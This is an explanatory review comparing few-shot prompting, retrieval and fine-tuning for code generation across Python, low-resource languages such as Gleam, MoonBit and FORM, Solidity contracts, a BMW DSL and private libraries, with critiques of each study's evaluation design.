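On general Python, DeepSeekCoder solved 50 problems without examples, 64 with three fixed examples, 65 with retrieved examples and 63 after fine-tuning. The differences between the last three are negligible. Fine-tuning on 20,000 exercises helped no more than putting three of them in the prompt, which suggests that DeepSeekCoder could already write most of these functions and mainly needed to be shown what a good answer looks like.

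StarCoder's results on Scikit-learn are very different. It solved 20 tasks without examples, 6 with fixed examples, 7 with retrieved ones and 31 after fine-tuning. Chance would produce a drop from 20 to 6 less than one time in a hundred, even if the six tasks were all ones it had failed without examples. Fine-tuning's lead over fixed examples, 31 tasks to 6, is even less likely to be due to chance. DeepSeekCoder also did slightly worse on Scikit-learn with examples, while fine-tuning helped it solve only one or two more tasks. Freire and colleagues suggest that retrieved examples sometimes led the models to add unnecessary operations.

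The OpenCV results show the largest differences but are the least informative, because there are only ten tasks and each one changes the score by ten percentage points. DeepSeekCoder solved five tasks after fine-tuning and none with fixed examples, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in sixteen.

This comparison meets most of the conditions for fairness, but its main weakness is in the tuning. The researchers tried between one and ten examples in the prompt but report the results for three, which may not be the best number for each model and domain. They also tried several LoRA settings and tracked the HumanEval score during training. This risks favouring settings that happen to suit HumanEval, although they recommend choosing the final model by similarity on a separate validation set. A modest bias could matter for StarCoder's gain of 2.3 points on general Python, but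 hardly for the result on Scikit-learn.

### Resemblance and correctness

Fixed examples cut StarCoder's pass@1 on Scikit-learn by more than two-thirds but raised its similarity score from 62.8 to 68.0. On general Python, DeepSeekCoder solved 14 more problems with fixed examples, but its similarity score fell by two points. The two scores measure different things and use different tasks, since the similarity score comes from held-out exercises that GPT-4o wrote. Fine-tuning has an advantage on those exercises because the model has just trained on thousands of other programs by GPT-4o.

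One HumanEval problem shows how little resemblance can say about correctness. It asks for the *n*th number of a sequence that begins 0, 0, 2, 0 and continues with the sum of the previous four numbers. The unadapted model wrote a recursive function that handled the first three starting values but omitted the fourth:

```python
elif n == 3:
    return 0
```

Without these two lines, the function keeps calling itself with ever smaller numbers until Python stops it. When given retrieved examples, the model wrote the same function with them, and it passed. A similarity score would barely distinguish the two versions. The fine-tuned model also passed, with a shorter program that builds a list and repeatedly adds up its last four entries.

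Earlier evidence for fine-tuning relies heavily on how closely generated programs resemble reference answers. *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Techniques for Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods with putting examples in the prompt, using models small enough for a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The researchers used two datasets: Conala, which has mostly one-line Python answers from the website Stack Overflow, and CodeAlpacaPy, which has longer programs. Both approaches drew on the same training examples, a little over 2,100 in each dataset. Neither dataset has tests, so the researchers counted how often at least one of ten generated programs was identical to the reference.

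On Conala, CodeLlama-7B produced an exact match for 7.7% of the tasks without examples, 29.8% with randomly chosen examples, 35.2% with retrieved ones and 39.3% after LoRA. The jump from 7.7% to 29.8% probably owes a lot to form. One task asks for code to "map two lists 'keys' and 'values' into a dictionary", and the reference is:

```python
dict([(k, v) for k, v in zip(keys, values)])
```

The shorter `dict(zip(keys, values))` counts as a failure even though it does the same thing. A model can therefore improve its score by learning how the dataset's contributors tend to write, without solving any more problems. Fine-tuning is good at this, and its four-point lead over retrieval may come entirely from it. On CodeAlpacaPy, LoRA reached 16.2%, compared with 11.6% for random examples, and retrieved examples did worse than random ones.

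Weyssow and colleagues ran tests on a third dataset, APPS, which has programming problems at three levels of difficulty. LoRA training on 4,500 problems raised the pass@1 of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct from 4.2% to 5.6% on the easiest level, left it near 1% on the middle level and lowered it from 0.6% to 0.3% on the hardest. They couldn't compare these results with few-shot prompting because prompts with examples needed more memory than the graphics card had. They therefore have no test results that compare the two methods.

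A more recent comparison has a better design but a similar problem. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,470 programs in Solidity, the main language for contracts that run on the Ethereum blockchain. They used the same 4,376 training programs for random examples, retrieval and LoRA fine-tuning, and tested on 547 others. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a BLEU score of 18.8 without examples, 22.2 with two random examples and 32.0 with two retrieved ones. Fine-tuning did best overall across the three models tested.

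The study used similarity scores because a contract with sound logic often fails to compile when a library or the right compiler version is missing. The average description in the dataset has 62 tokens, while the average contract has about 1,740 tokens and 19 functions. A description that short leaves most of the contract unspecified, so a model can score well only by guessing what the original programmer wrote. Ethereum developers also copy each other's code extensively, so the large gain from retrieval may partly come from finding near-copies of the test contracts. Fine-tuning could benefit from the same copies. The scores therefore show that both methods make the output look more like real Solidity, but not that either produces more working contracts.

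The ranking of the two methods can also reverse on related tasks other than writing programs. In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), prompting with two retrieved examples slightly outperformed a fine-tuned Gemini-1.5-Flash. In *When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval and no fine-tuning wrote the best code-review comments.

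### GPT-4 against fine-tuned models

*Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using a different base model for each. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and took scores for 17 fine-tuned models, across three kinds of coding task, from public leaderboards. In the program-writing tests, GPT-4 with its best prompt solved 74.4% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 65.8% for the best competitor. But on MBPP, GPT-4 solved about 40% with every prompt, while the best competitor solved 67.7%.

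The gap of 27 to 28 points on MBPP probably isn't strong evidence for fine-tuning. The top entry on both benchmarks is CODE-T, which leaves the model's weights alone. It has the model write its own tests and uses them to choose among many candidate programs. Excluding CODE-T doesn't remove the gap, because the second-best MBPP entry, StarCoder2, scored nearly as high, at 66.2%. The prompts are a likelier explanation. The published template gives GPT-4 only the description of the function. In Google's 2021 experiments on MBPP, the prompt also included three tests, which reveal the function's name and the form of its arguments. Without them, GPT-4 could write a correct function and fail because it had chosen another name. HumanEval problems include the function's header, which would explain why GPT-4 did well there. The template also required the whole program to be on one line, which is awkward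 in Python, but this applied to both benchmarks.

Adding three retrieved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on MBPP by only one point and lowered its score on HumanEval from 69.5% to 64.6%.

Shin and colleagues also asked 27 graduate students and 10 professionals to improve GPT-4's answers through conversation. They report a gain of 18.3 BLEU points for code generation on six problems, but this compares the best conversational result with an automated prompt that had done worse than the basic one. The average conversational result scored 53.2, below the basic prompt's 57.3. More usefully, they found that adding context, such as the signatures of other methods in the same class, improved the generated code more than any other kind of follow-up, which fits the earlier results on input-output examples.

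### Larger models

Few comparisons include larger models. In *ChronoLLM*, Wang, Negrut and colleagues (2025) adapted models with up to 70 billion weights to PyChrono, a Python library for simulating mechanical systems such as vehicles. They compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing documentation and code examples. They scored the scripts with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares program structure and data flow, and with a language model as judge.

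| Model and method | CodeBLEU | Judge with reference and documentation | Judge with documentation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unadapted | 0.61 | 41.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt | 0.61 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unadapted | 0.60 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt | 0.60 | 40.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 43.1 | 38.7 |
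| Llama-3.1-8B, unadapted | 0.57 | 37.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | 0.60 | 39.1 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o-mini's scripts very close to the reference scripts, and the judge rated them far higher when it could see those references. When the judge had only the documentation, it preferred the prompted version of every model and ranked the fine-tuned version last. Perhaps the fine-tuned models' scripts looked more like the references without being better simulations, or perhaps the judge couldn't recognise correct code without a reference, which is plausible because the library's functions have changed repeatedly. Running the scripts would help settle this. The one worked example with a direct comparison favours fine-tuning. When asked for a double pendulum, unadapted GPT-4o-mini mixed old and new function names and called functions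 that don't exist, while the fine-tuned version's script ran without errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such requests resemble the training data.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, ran the generated programs for 599 problems that ask for well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. When GPT-OSS-20B's prompt included a GitHub implementation of the requested algorithm, which gives away more than an ordinary demonstration, the share of problems solved rose only from 88.0% to 90.2%. Across 13 models, the average fell by 0.4 points. The code helped more on the 219 problems that the models had mostly failed, where the success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.9%. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, since problems selected for low scores tend to score higher on any second attempt.

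Maveli and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with LoRA on correct programs for 367 problems and tested it on 152 problems about other algorithms. Its score rose from 90.1% (137 problems) to 94.1% (143 problems). This gain is larger than the 2.2 points from prompting, but the two were measured on different sets of problems. It also shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment with three new random divisions of the algorithms into training and test sets. The average gain was then 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so fine-tuning must have lowered the score in at least one of the three.

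## Which works better in a programming language the model has barely seen?

On general Python, fine-tuning added little when a model could already write most of the programs. In a new or specialised language, a model may not know the syntax, so there is more to gain. Fine-tuning has generally beaten examples in the prompt when the model knew almost nothing of the language. Large models that already know some of the language have sometimes done better with examples, and fine-tuning has made one of them worse. Some recent models have done well without either method, by searching the manual and running a compiler.

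### Gleam and MoonBit

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) compared the methods on Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages whose first stable releases came out in 2024. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 public repositories in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python. The two languages stand in for private company languages, which also have little or no public code.

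The researchers had no benchmark for Gleam or MoonBit, so they translated problems from three others: 154 from HumanEval, 355 from MBPP and 227 harder ones from McEval. ChatGPT drafted the translations, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Each model attempted every problem ten times. On the McEval problems, four instruction-tuned models scored 59% to 89% in Python and Java, and 27% to 84% in less common languages such as Haskell and Racket. In Gleam and MoonBit, none scored above 1.1%.

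Scores on the easier problems were higher, but some of those problems need almost no knowledge of the language. One is to compute the volume of a cube, and the prompt already contains the function's header. The line `return l * l * l;` is correct in both MoonBit and Java. This helps explain how GPT-4o solved 16.5% of the MBPP problems in MoonBit without help.

Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both used functions from GitHub that came with a description, 13,534 in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit. For each request, few-shot prompting put the five functions with the most similar embeddings in the prompt. Fine-tuning trained the model on the whole set with LoRA. The researchers also tried documentation retrieval, which used GPT-4o-mini to plan the program in steps, write a search query for each step and summarise the passages it found.

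On Gleam, Qwen 3 32B solved 23.57% of the HumanEval problems, 37.32% of MBPP and 3.88% of the hard set after fine-tuning. GPT-4o with five examples, the strongest prompted model overall, solved 15.45%, 30.37% and 1.23%. On MoonBit, o3-mini with five examples slightly beat the fine-tuned Qwen model on HumanEval (39% to 35%) and MBPP (46% to 42%), but not on the hard set (12% to 13%). These comparisons are between different models, but two Qwen models with 32 billion weights were tested with both methods. Fine-tuning beat both prompting with examples and documentation retrieval for each of them.

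### Why examples were not enough

A program with a syntax error can't run, so it fails every test even if its logic is right. In better-known languages, syntax errors typically caused less than 10% of failures. In Gleam and MoonBit, they caused about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. Including five examples in the prompt reduced syntax errors by only 15%, and retrieving documentation reduced them by 9%. In Gleam, syntax errors remained the main cause of failure for every prompted model. Training on Gleam reduced their share of failures to less than 20%.

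Five functions show only part of a language's grammar, and the next program may need a construct that none of them contains. To test how much this matters, the researchers made a manual for each language that covered everything the benchmark problems require. GPT-4.1 summarised the relevant documentation, and two of the researchers checked the result. The manual gives prompting an unrealistic advantage, because nobody could write it without knowing the tasks in advance. With the manual, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did almost as well as its fine-tuned version on the easier MoonBit problems. In Gleam it still solved only 15.6% of HumanEval, compared with 24.7% after fine-tuning.

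Models may also fall back on patterns from other languages even when the prompt contains the right rules, so missing information doesn't seem to be the whole problem. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and Srinivasa (2026) gave models the formal rules of a language and asked whether particular programs were valid. The models relied on what they had learned in pretraining instead of applying the rules systematically, and they did especially badly when the researchers had modified the rules. This evidence is indirect because the models judged programs rather than writing them.

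Examples helped more in MoonBit than in Gleam. Giagnorio and colleagues point out that MoonBit's designers had AI tools in mind. The language's resemblance to Rust, which is much more common, may also have made the examples easier to follow. Another way to prevent syntax errors is to block, as the model writes, any token that would break the grammar. This needs no training, but it wouldn't teach the model which library functions exist. The researchers left it for future work.

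### Training on whole files

Fine-tuning on pairs of a description and a function leaves out most of the available code. Many functions have no description, and a file also contains imports, type definitions and other code that shows how a program fits together. Further pre-training can use all of this, because it continues the model's original training on plain text. The researchers trained on whole files and the official documentation, which gave them 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, compared with 3.6 million and 0.5 million in the fine-tuning sets.

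Further pre-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so Giagnorio and colleagues applied it to base models, which haven't learned to follow them. A base model is acceptable for a benchmark where it only has to complete a function, but not for a coding assistant that developers talk to in their own words.

They restored this ability by transferring weights. The method needs a base model, its instruction-tuned version, and a copy of the base model with further training on the new language. All three have the same architecture, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the others:

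```
new model = further-trained base + (instruction-tuned − base)
```

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruction-tuned version and 0.46 after further training. Instruction tuning added 0.03, so the new weight is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. The calculation needs no training and can run on an ordinary processor. It works well only if the two changes don't interfere with each other much.

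Because the further training used LoRA, the further-trained base is the original matrix W plus the correction (α/r)BA. Subtracting W and adding the instruction-tuned matrix therefore gives the instruction-tuned model plus that same correction. In effect, the researchers trained the correction for the language on the base model and then added it to the instruction-tuned model.

The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in percent. The first three rows use the instruction-tuned version.

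| Method | Gleam: HumanEval | Gleam: MBPP | Gleam: hard | MoonBit: HumanEval | MoonBit: MBPP | MoonBit: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 17.8 | 0.9 |
| Tailored manual | 15.6 | 25.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 39.4 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.7 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 34.7 | 37.4 | 10.9 |
| Further pre-training of the base | 33.0 | 47.4 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 25.9 |
| Weight transfer | 56.2 | 53.8 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 32.6 |

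Weight transfer had the best score in every column. On the hard problems, it raised the model's MoonBit score close to its unaided scores in Racket (33.0%) and Haskell (31.6%), but still far below its Python score (70.6%). The large gain on Gleam suggests that the further-trained base model had learned more of the language than its own scores showed.

Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the advantage of further pre-training over fine-tuning to the larger amount of data. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of amount, because the two methods also used different kinds of data and started from different versions of the model. The pre-training set was about 8 times as large as the fine-tuning set for Gleam and 27 times as large for MoonBit, yet on HumanEval and MBPP, further pre-training had a smaller lead in MoonBit than in Gleam. Training on equal numbers of tokens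 would show how much the amount matters.

Weight transfer also worked for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, which went from 18.6% to 51.9% on HumanEval in Gleam and from 4.4% to 22.3% on the hard problems. On average, the 8B model beat the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B by 12 points. Its gains were smaller in MoonBit, where its syntax errors rose from 545 to 1,863. It still solved more of the easier MoonBit problems than before because it made far fewer errors of other kinds.

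### Languages that the model partly knows

An earlier study by the same researchers shows a different pattern. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, tested R and Racket, which are less common than Python but do appear in training data. They used 161 HumanEval problems and 50 attempts at each. The prompt contained two fixed examples, and the fine-tuning sets had 37,592 R functions and 40,489 Racket functions. These are the pass@1 scores for three sizes of DeepSeek Coder:

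| Model size | R: no examples | R: two examples | R: fine-tuned | Racket: no examples | Racket: two examples | Racket: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 13.9% | 14.1% | 16.7% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| 7B | 29.6% | 30.9% | 26.4% | 20.4% | 24.6% | 31.7% |
| 33B | 30.2% | 38.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

Fine-tuning was best for the smallest model but harmed the largest, which gained from examples in both languages. Examples also raised the R score of GitHub Copilot, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, from 32.7% to 41.1%. In most cases, examples helped more than a list of rules for translating Python into the new language, just as they had a slight advantage over documentation in Gleam and MoonBit.

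Giagnorio and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning sets were too small to update a model with 33 billion weights properly, but an older result makes this doubtful. The training data came from MultiPL-T, a method for languages with little public code that Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2024) developed in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*. When they fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek Coder 33B on nearly the same Racket data, its score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%.

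The 2025 study started from the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 32.5%. Fine-tuning may have undone some of the gains from instruction tuning. This isn't certain, because the training settings also differed, but it fits the later success of training a base model first and adding instruction-following afterwards. The instruction-tuned models could hardly write Gleam or MoonBit, so fine-tuning had little ability to undo in those languages.

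MultiPL-T starts with 133,168 Python functions that have descriptions and tests. StarCoderBase-15B, an open code model, tries 50 or 100 times to translate each function into the new language. A conventional compiler translates the tests, which can't introduce the errors that a language model might make. The method keeps only translations that pass, after removing near-duplicates. Fine-tuning StarCoderBase-15B on the results raised its pass@1 in all five languages:

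| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9% | 19.9% |
| Racket | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| R | 10.2% | 17.3% |
| Julia | 21.1% | 35.2% |
| Lua | 26.6% | 31.0% |

Training on more human-written code barely helped the smaller StarCoderBase-1B in OCaml and Racket, and lowered its score in Lua. The model had already seen that code in its original training, whereas most of the Gleam and MoonBit files were probably new to the Qwen models. Fine-tuning StarCoderBase-1B on code translated from Python made its Racket style slightly worse. Two experienced Racket teachers graded 35 working programs it wrote before this fine-tuning and 35 it wrote after, and the average grade fell from 89.5% to 85.2%.

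### An 8B model for particle physics

MultiPL-T works only if the model can sometimes write a correct translation, which rules it out for a language like Gleam. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, faced the same problem with FORM, a language for the very long algebraic expressions of particle physics. Without documentation, no model he tested wrote a valid program for any of 100 open-ended FORM tasks.

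He had DeepSeek-V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 304 billion parameters, write about 10,000 candidate programs. Software ran each one in FORM and discarded those that failed or gave trivial results, and a second model checked that each program matched its description. The programs that passed, together with tutorial programs and questions about the language, made up 4,633 training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them with QLoRA took about 35 minutes on one graphics card.

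The table compares the result, FORM-8B, with larger models whose prompts contained the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide. It shows how often a program's output matched the reference. On the three smaller sets, FORM itself checked whether the two were equal.

| Model | 664 fully specified tasks | 89 open-ended tasks | 41 tutorial tasks | 22 complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORM-8B, no guide | 97.7% | 18.0% | 14.6% | 50.0% |
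| GLM-5.2 (756B), guide | 75.5% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.3 (756B), guide | 67.8% | 5.6% | 19.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (304B), guide | 62.3% | 3.4% | 14.6% | 54.5% |

FORM-8B beat the best larger model by 22 points on the fully specified tasks. It also led on the open-ended tasks, but the same process generated the reference solutions for those tasks and FORM-8B's training data, so the model may have learned some arbitrary conventions. The leading models can't be reliably ranked on the two smallest sets.

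None of the study's prompts contained demonstrations, so it is better evidence against a short syntax guide than against few-shot prompting. A current context window could hold a much longer manual and hundreds of working programs. Chargeishvili tested no proprietary models, citing cost and reproducibility, and he built the benchmarks himself. But in one comparison that used the same base model throughout, Qwen3-8B wrote programs that ran for 34% of the open-ended tasks with the guide, and for 83% after fine-tuning, without the guide.

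A program that runs may still be wrong. When asked to add up the powers of a symbol in a loop, FORM-8B wrote a valid program that overwrote the sum at every step, so it printed x⁵ instead of x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵. Many of the open-ended instructions were also too vague to determine one correct output, which partly explains why 83% of the programs ran but only 18% matched the expected output.

The mix of training examples mattered more than their number. A version of the model trained on only the 2,465 fully specified examples scored 96.1% on tasks of that kind, but its programs ran for just 29% of the open-ended tasks. Training on the full mix lowered the model's scores on three general benchmarks by at most 2.6 points.

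Examples made from documentation have also worked for Excel formulas. *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) reports that a teacher model can write textbook-quality examples from function descriptions, and that fine-tuning on them has advantages over retrieval.

### Solidity contracts that don't compile

Solidity is more common than FORM or Gleam, but the three models Chen and colleagues tested, each with about seven billion weights, still struggled to write whole contracts in it. Randomly chosen examples helped most when the prompt contained two. When the examples were retrieved, two still worked best for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, but three worked best for CodeLlama. Whole contracts are long, so each extra example adds a lot to the prompt, and the researchers suggest that irrelevant details then distract the model.

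Fine-tuning scored highest on BLEU and on SolidityScore, which the researchers designed to depend less on exact wording. SolidityScore compares token embeddings from a model trained on Solidity and gives more weight to tokens that matter in contracts. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.557 on this measure without examples, 0.639 with the best number of retrieved examples and 0.647 after fine-tuning, so retrieval achieved most of the gain.

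All the methods looked worse when the contracts were compiled. After fine-tuning, 68.9% of Qwen2.5-Coder's contracts had valid syntax, but only 31.3% compiled. For the other two models, fewer than 10% compiled. In preliminary tests, almost none of the contracts from prompted models compiled, so fine-tuning's practical advantage may be larger than its advantage in text scores. Some contracts failed to compile only because a library was missing, and a contract that compiles may still not do what its description says.

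### Stronger models with a manual and a compiler

The models in the Gleam and MoonBit experiments are old by current standards. The closest evidence on stronger ones comes from Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who tested models on Cangjie, a language Huawei released in June 2024, in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*. They translated 155 HumanEval problems and compared four ways of using each model: with no help, with one search of the documentation before writing the program, with up to five searches, and as an agent that could browse the documentation, run code and try its program on some of the tests. A separate set of hidden tests determined the score.

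| Model | No help | One search | Up to five searches | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

A DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion weights scored 34.8% after further pre-training and fine-tuning on Cangjie. All three larger models beat it after a single search of the documentation. This shows that a team may get further by giving a strong model the documentation than by training a small one. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is the weaker method, since Shen and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the larger models. The FORM-8B result favors training the small model, but the larger models in that comparison had only the start of a syntax guide and couldn't search for more.

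Much of the agent's advantage came from running code. Without it, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 73.6% to 53.6%, about the same as with documentation searches alone. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025), from Microsoft, compared four techniques that leave the weights unchanged and likewise found tool calling particularly effective.

How well models write a new language can also change quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old, solved 45% of the Cangjie problems without help. The training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini ended in October 2023, before Gleam's first stable release, so newer models may need less help with Gleam. Age alone doesn't ensure that models can write a language, though. FORM dates from 1984, but GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, still couldn't write a valid program for any of the 100 open-ended tasks without documentation.

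## Which works better for a company's own libraries and specialised languages?

A newer model may have learned Gleam from public code, but it can't have learned a company's private library, so the company has to supply that knowledge in every prompt or through training. When researchers tested both methods on the same small model, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. But a strong model given well-chosen examples has matched a weaker fine-tuned one, and what a model learns about a library in training goes out of date when the library changes.

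### Editing several files at once at BMW

BMW Financial Services uses its own DSL to describe its products for each regional market, and a generator turns the DSL files into Java and TypeScript. The files depend on each other, so adding one attribute to a finance product can require changes in several places. In *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, Chand, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adapted two code models, each with about seven billion weights, to make such changes from an instruction in plain English. Each model received a market's files as one structured document and had to return the complete updated set. The average training example had about 200 lines in six files.

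Each model was tested on 105 examples under three conditions: with the request alone, with a summary of the grammar and one demonstration, and after QLoRA training on 774 examples. An exact match means that the whole set of files matches. The score for file structure measures whether the output has the right files and folders, with none missing or added. The score for edits covers only the lines that should have changed. Small errors lower it sharply, so a line that is 90% right scores only 0.59.

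| Model and method | Exact match | File structure | Edits | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, request only | 0.076 | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, rules and one demonstration | 0.171 | 0.958 | 0.586 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned | 0.629 | 0.990 | 0.834 | 0.976 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, request only | 0.371 | 0.783 | 0.522 | 0.762 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, rules and one demonstration | 0.448 | 0.865 | 0.567 | 0.825 |
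| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned | 0.657 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.986 |

For Qwen, the rules and the demonstration achieved 90% of fine-tuning's gain in file structure but less than half of its gain in the edits. DeepSeek shows the same pattern with lower shares, 38% and 14%. This makes sense, because one demonstration can show what an answer looks like but not which attribute types exist or which files depend on which.

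Fine-tuned DeepSeek always returned the right files, but 36 of its 105 answers differed from the reference. Most of the 36 were probably close to the reference, given the model's high scores on the other measures. However, a high BLEU score is weak evidence of this, because most of each answer is a copy of unchanged lines. Qwen with the demonstration, for example, scored 0.898 on BLEU but got only 18 answers exactly right.

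To see how much the near misses matter, the researchers ran BMW's generator on 20 answers from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, four for each of five operations. The generator accepted 18, including all those that created a market or deleted something. The two it rejected were both additions. One used an attribute type that doesn't exist, and the other put an unnecessary attribute in a layer where the rules forbid it. A developer could fix either by changing one line. The generator checks only whether it can process the files, so an accepted answer may still not do what the instruction asked. Four developers who use the DSL daily rated the same kind of output 4.5 out of 5 for semantic correctness. The researchers didn't run the generator on answers from the prompted models, so this test doesn't compare the methods.

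The comparison also favours fine-tuning because the prompt included only one demonstration, while fine-tuning used 774 training examples. Chand and colleagues decided against adding more demonstrations because this would lengthen the prompt and require more work from the user. But software could have retrieved the most similar training examples for each request with no extra work from the user.

### Seeing a function and using it

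A company could also put its library's documentation in the prompt, but a search for the right page might miss it. To rule out that problem, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, gave the model the exact specification of every function that a task needs. Their tasks use ndonnx, a library that builds array calculations for the model format ONNX, and numba-cuda, which runs Python on graphics cards. Both libraries are public, but they date from 2024 and the small models in the study could recall almost none of their function signatures, so they are reasonable substitutes for private ones.

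On 187 numba-cuda tasks, the specifications raised pass@1 only from 8.13% to 13.10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.95% to 39.04% for DeepSeek-V3. These tasks need almost seven functions each, and a specification describes each function separately. The specifications helped more on 169 ndonnx tasks, which need fewer functions. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.86% to 30.36%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 23.37% to 52.60%, but DeepSeek-V3 reached only 37.87%. With 671 billion weights, DeepSeek-V3 should hardly be worse than Qwen at interpreting a specification, so something else, such as the form of its answers, may have lowered its score.

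Two failures of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B show how a model can go wrong with the right specification in front of it:

```python
# Scale every element of an array.
ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)                     # the model's call
ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain)     # a correct call

# Use a fallback value wherever y is zero.
ndonnx.where(y == 0)                         # the model's call
ndonnx.where(y == 0, fallback, quotient)     # a correct call
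```

According to the specification, `multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array, but the model skipped the conversion. `where` needs three arguments, but the model passed one. Both calls would be valid in NumPy, the standard array library for Python, which has functions with the same names. The model may therefore have written the calls as it would for NumPy instead of following the specification, much as models fall back on familiar languages when they write Gleam.

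Zhang and colleagues wanted to train such habits away, but a private library comes with few examples of its use. Their method, PriCoder, has the model write its own:

1. Software draws one to five functions from the library, and the model writes a task that calls for them, with a solution. A function that already appears in c accepted examples has a weight of 1/(c + 1)^0.7 in the draw. One with nine examples is therefore about a fifth as likely to come up as one with none.
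2. Once there are enough simple examples, the model merges two or three of them into a task that needs several functions together.
3. A parser discards programs with invalid syntax. The software then runs each remaining program on at least three tests that the model wrote, and a language model judges whether the task is realistic and the solution fits it.

For ndonnx, running the programs filtered out between 56% and 85% of those with valid syntax. Without this filter, Qwen's pass@1 after training was four points lower on ndonnx and seven points lower on numba-cuda. When the researchers gave Qwen the full documentation and asked for training examples, without the gradual build-up or the filter, training on those examples raised its numba-cuda score from 16.0% to only 17.9%.

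The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 20,000 examples for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda. Across three models and both libraries, this raised pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 by 13.5 to 31.7 points. For two of the models, they also tried few-shot prompting with the four most similar examples from the model's own training set. The table shows pass@1.

| Model and library | No help | Exact specifications | Four retrieved examples | Fine-tuned |
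|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ndonnx | 23.4% | 52.6% | 41.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, numba-cuda | 16.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ndonnx | 15.9% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numba-cuda | 8.1% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison of the two methods for an unfamiliar library, because they use the same model, the same pool of examples and real tests. Fine-tuning did better in every case. Prompting with retrieved examples, which needs no training, achieved about three-quarters of fine-tuning's gain for Qwen, and 38% and 59% of it for Llama. Prompting might have done better with more than four examples. The examples Qwen wrote for ndonnx use 3.7 functions on average, so four of them can show at most about 15 of the library's 179 functions.

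Qwen did best on ndonnx when given exact specifications, but no real system could supply them. The three documentation searches that Zhang and colleagues tested found only 4% to 23% of the functions the tasks needed.

The gains from training could come from learning the form of the tasks, as seems to have happened on some benchmarks for common languages. To check, the researchers trained Qwen on the numba-cuda examples and tested it on ndonnx. It scored 23.6%, about the same as without training, so training on a library's own examples must teach the model something about that library.

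### Why training on the source code backfired

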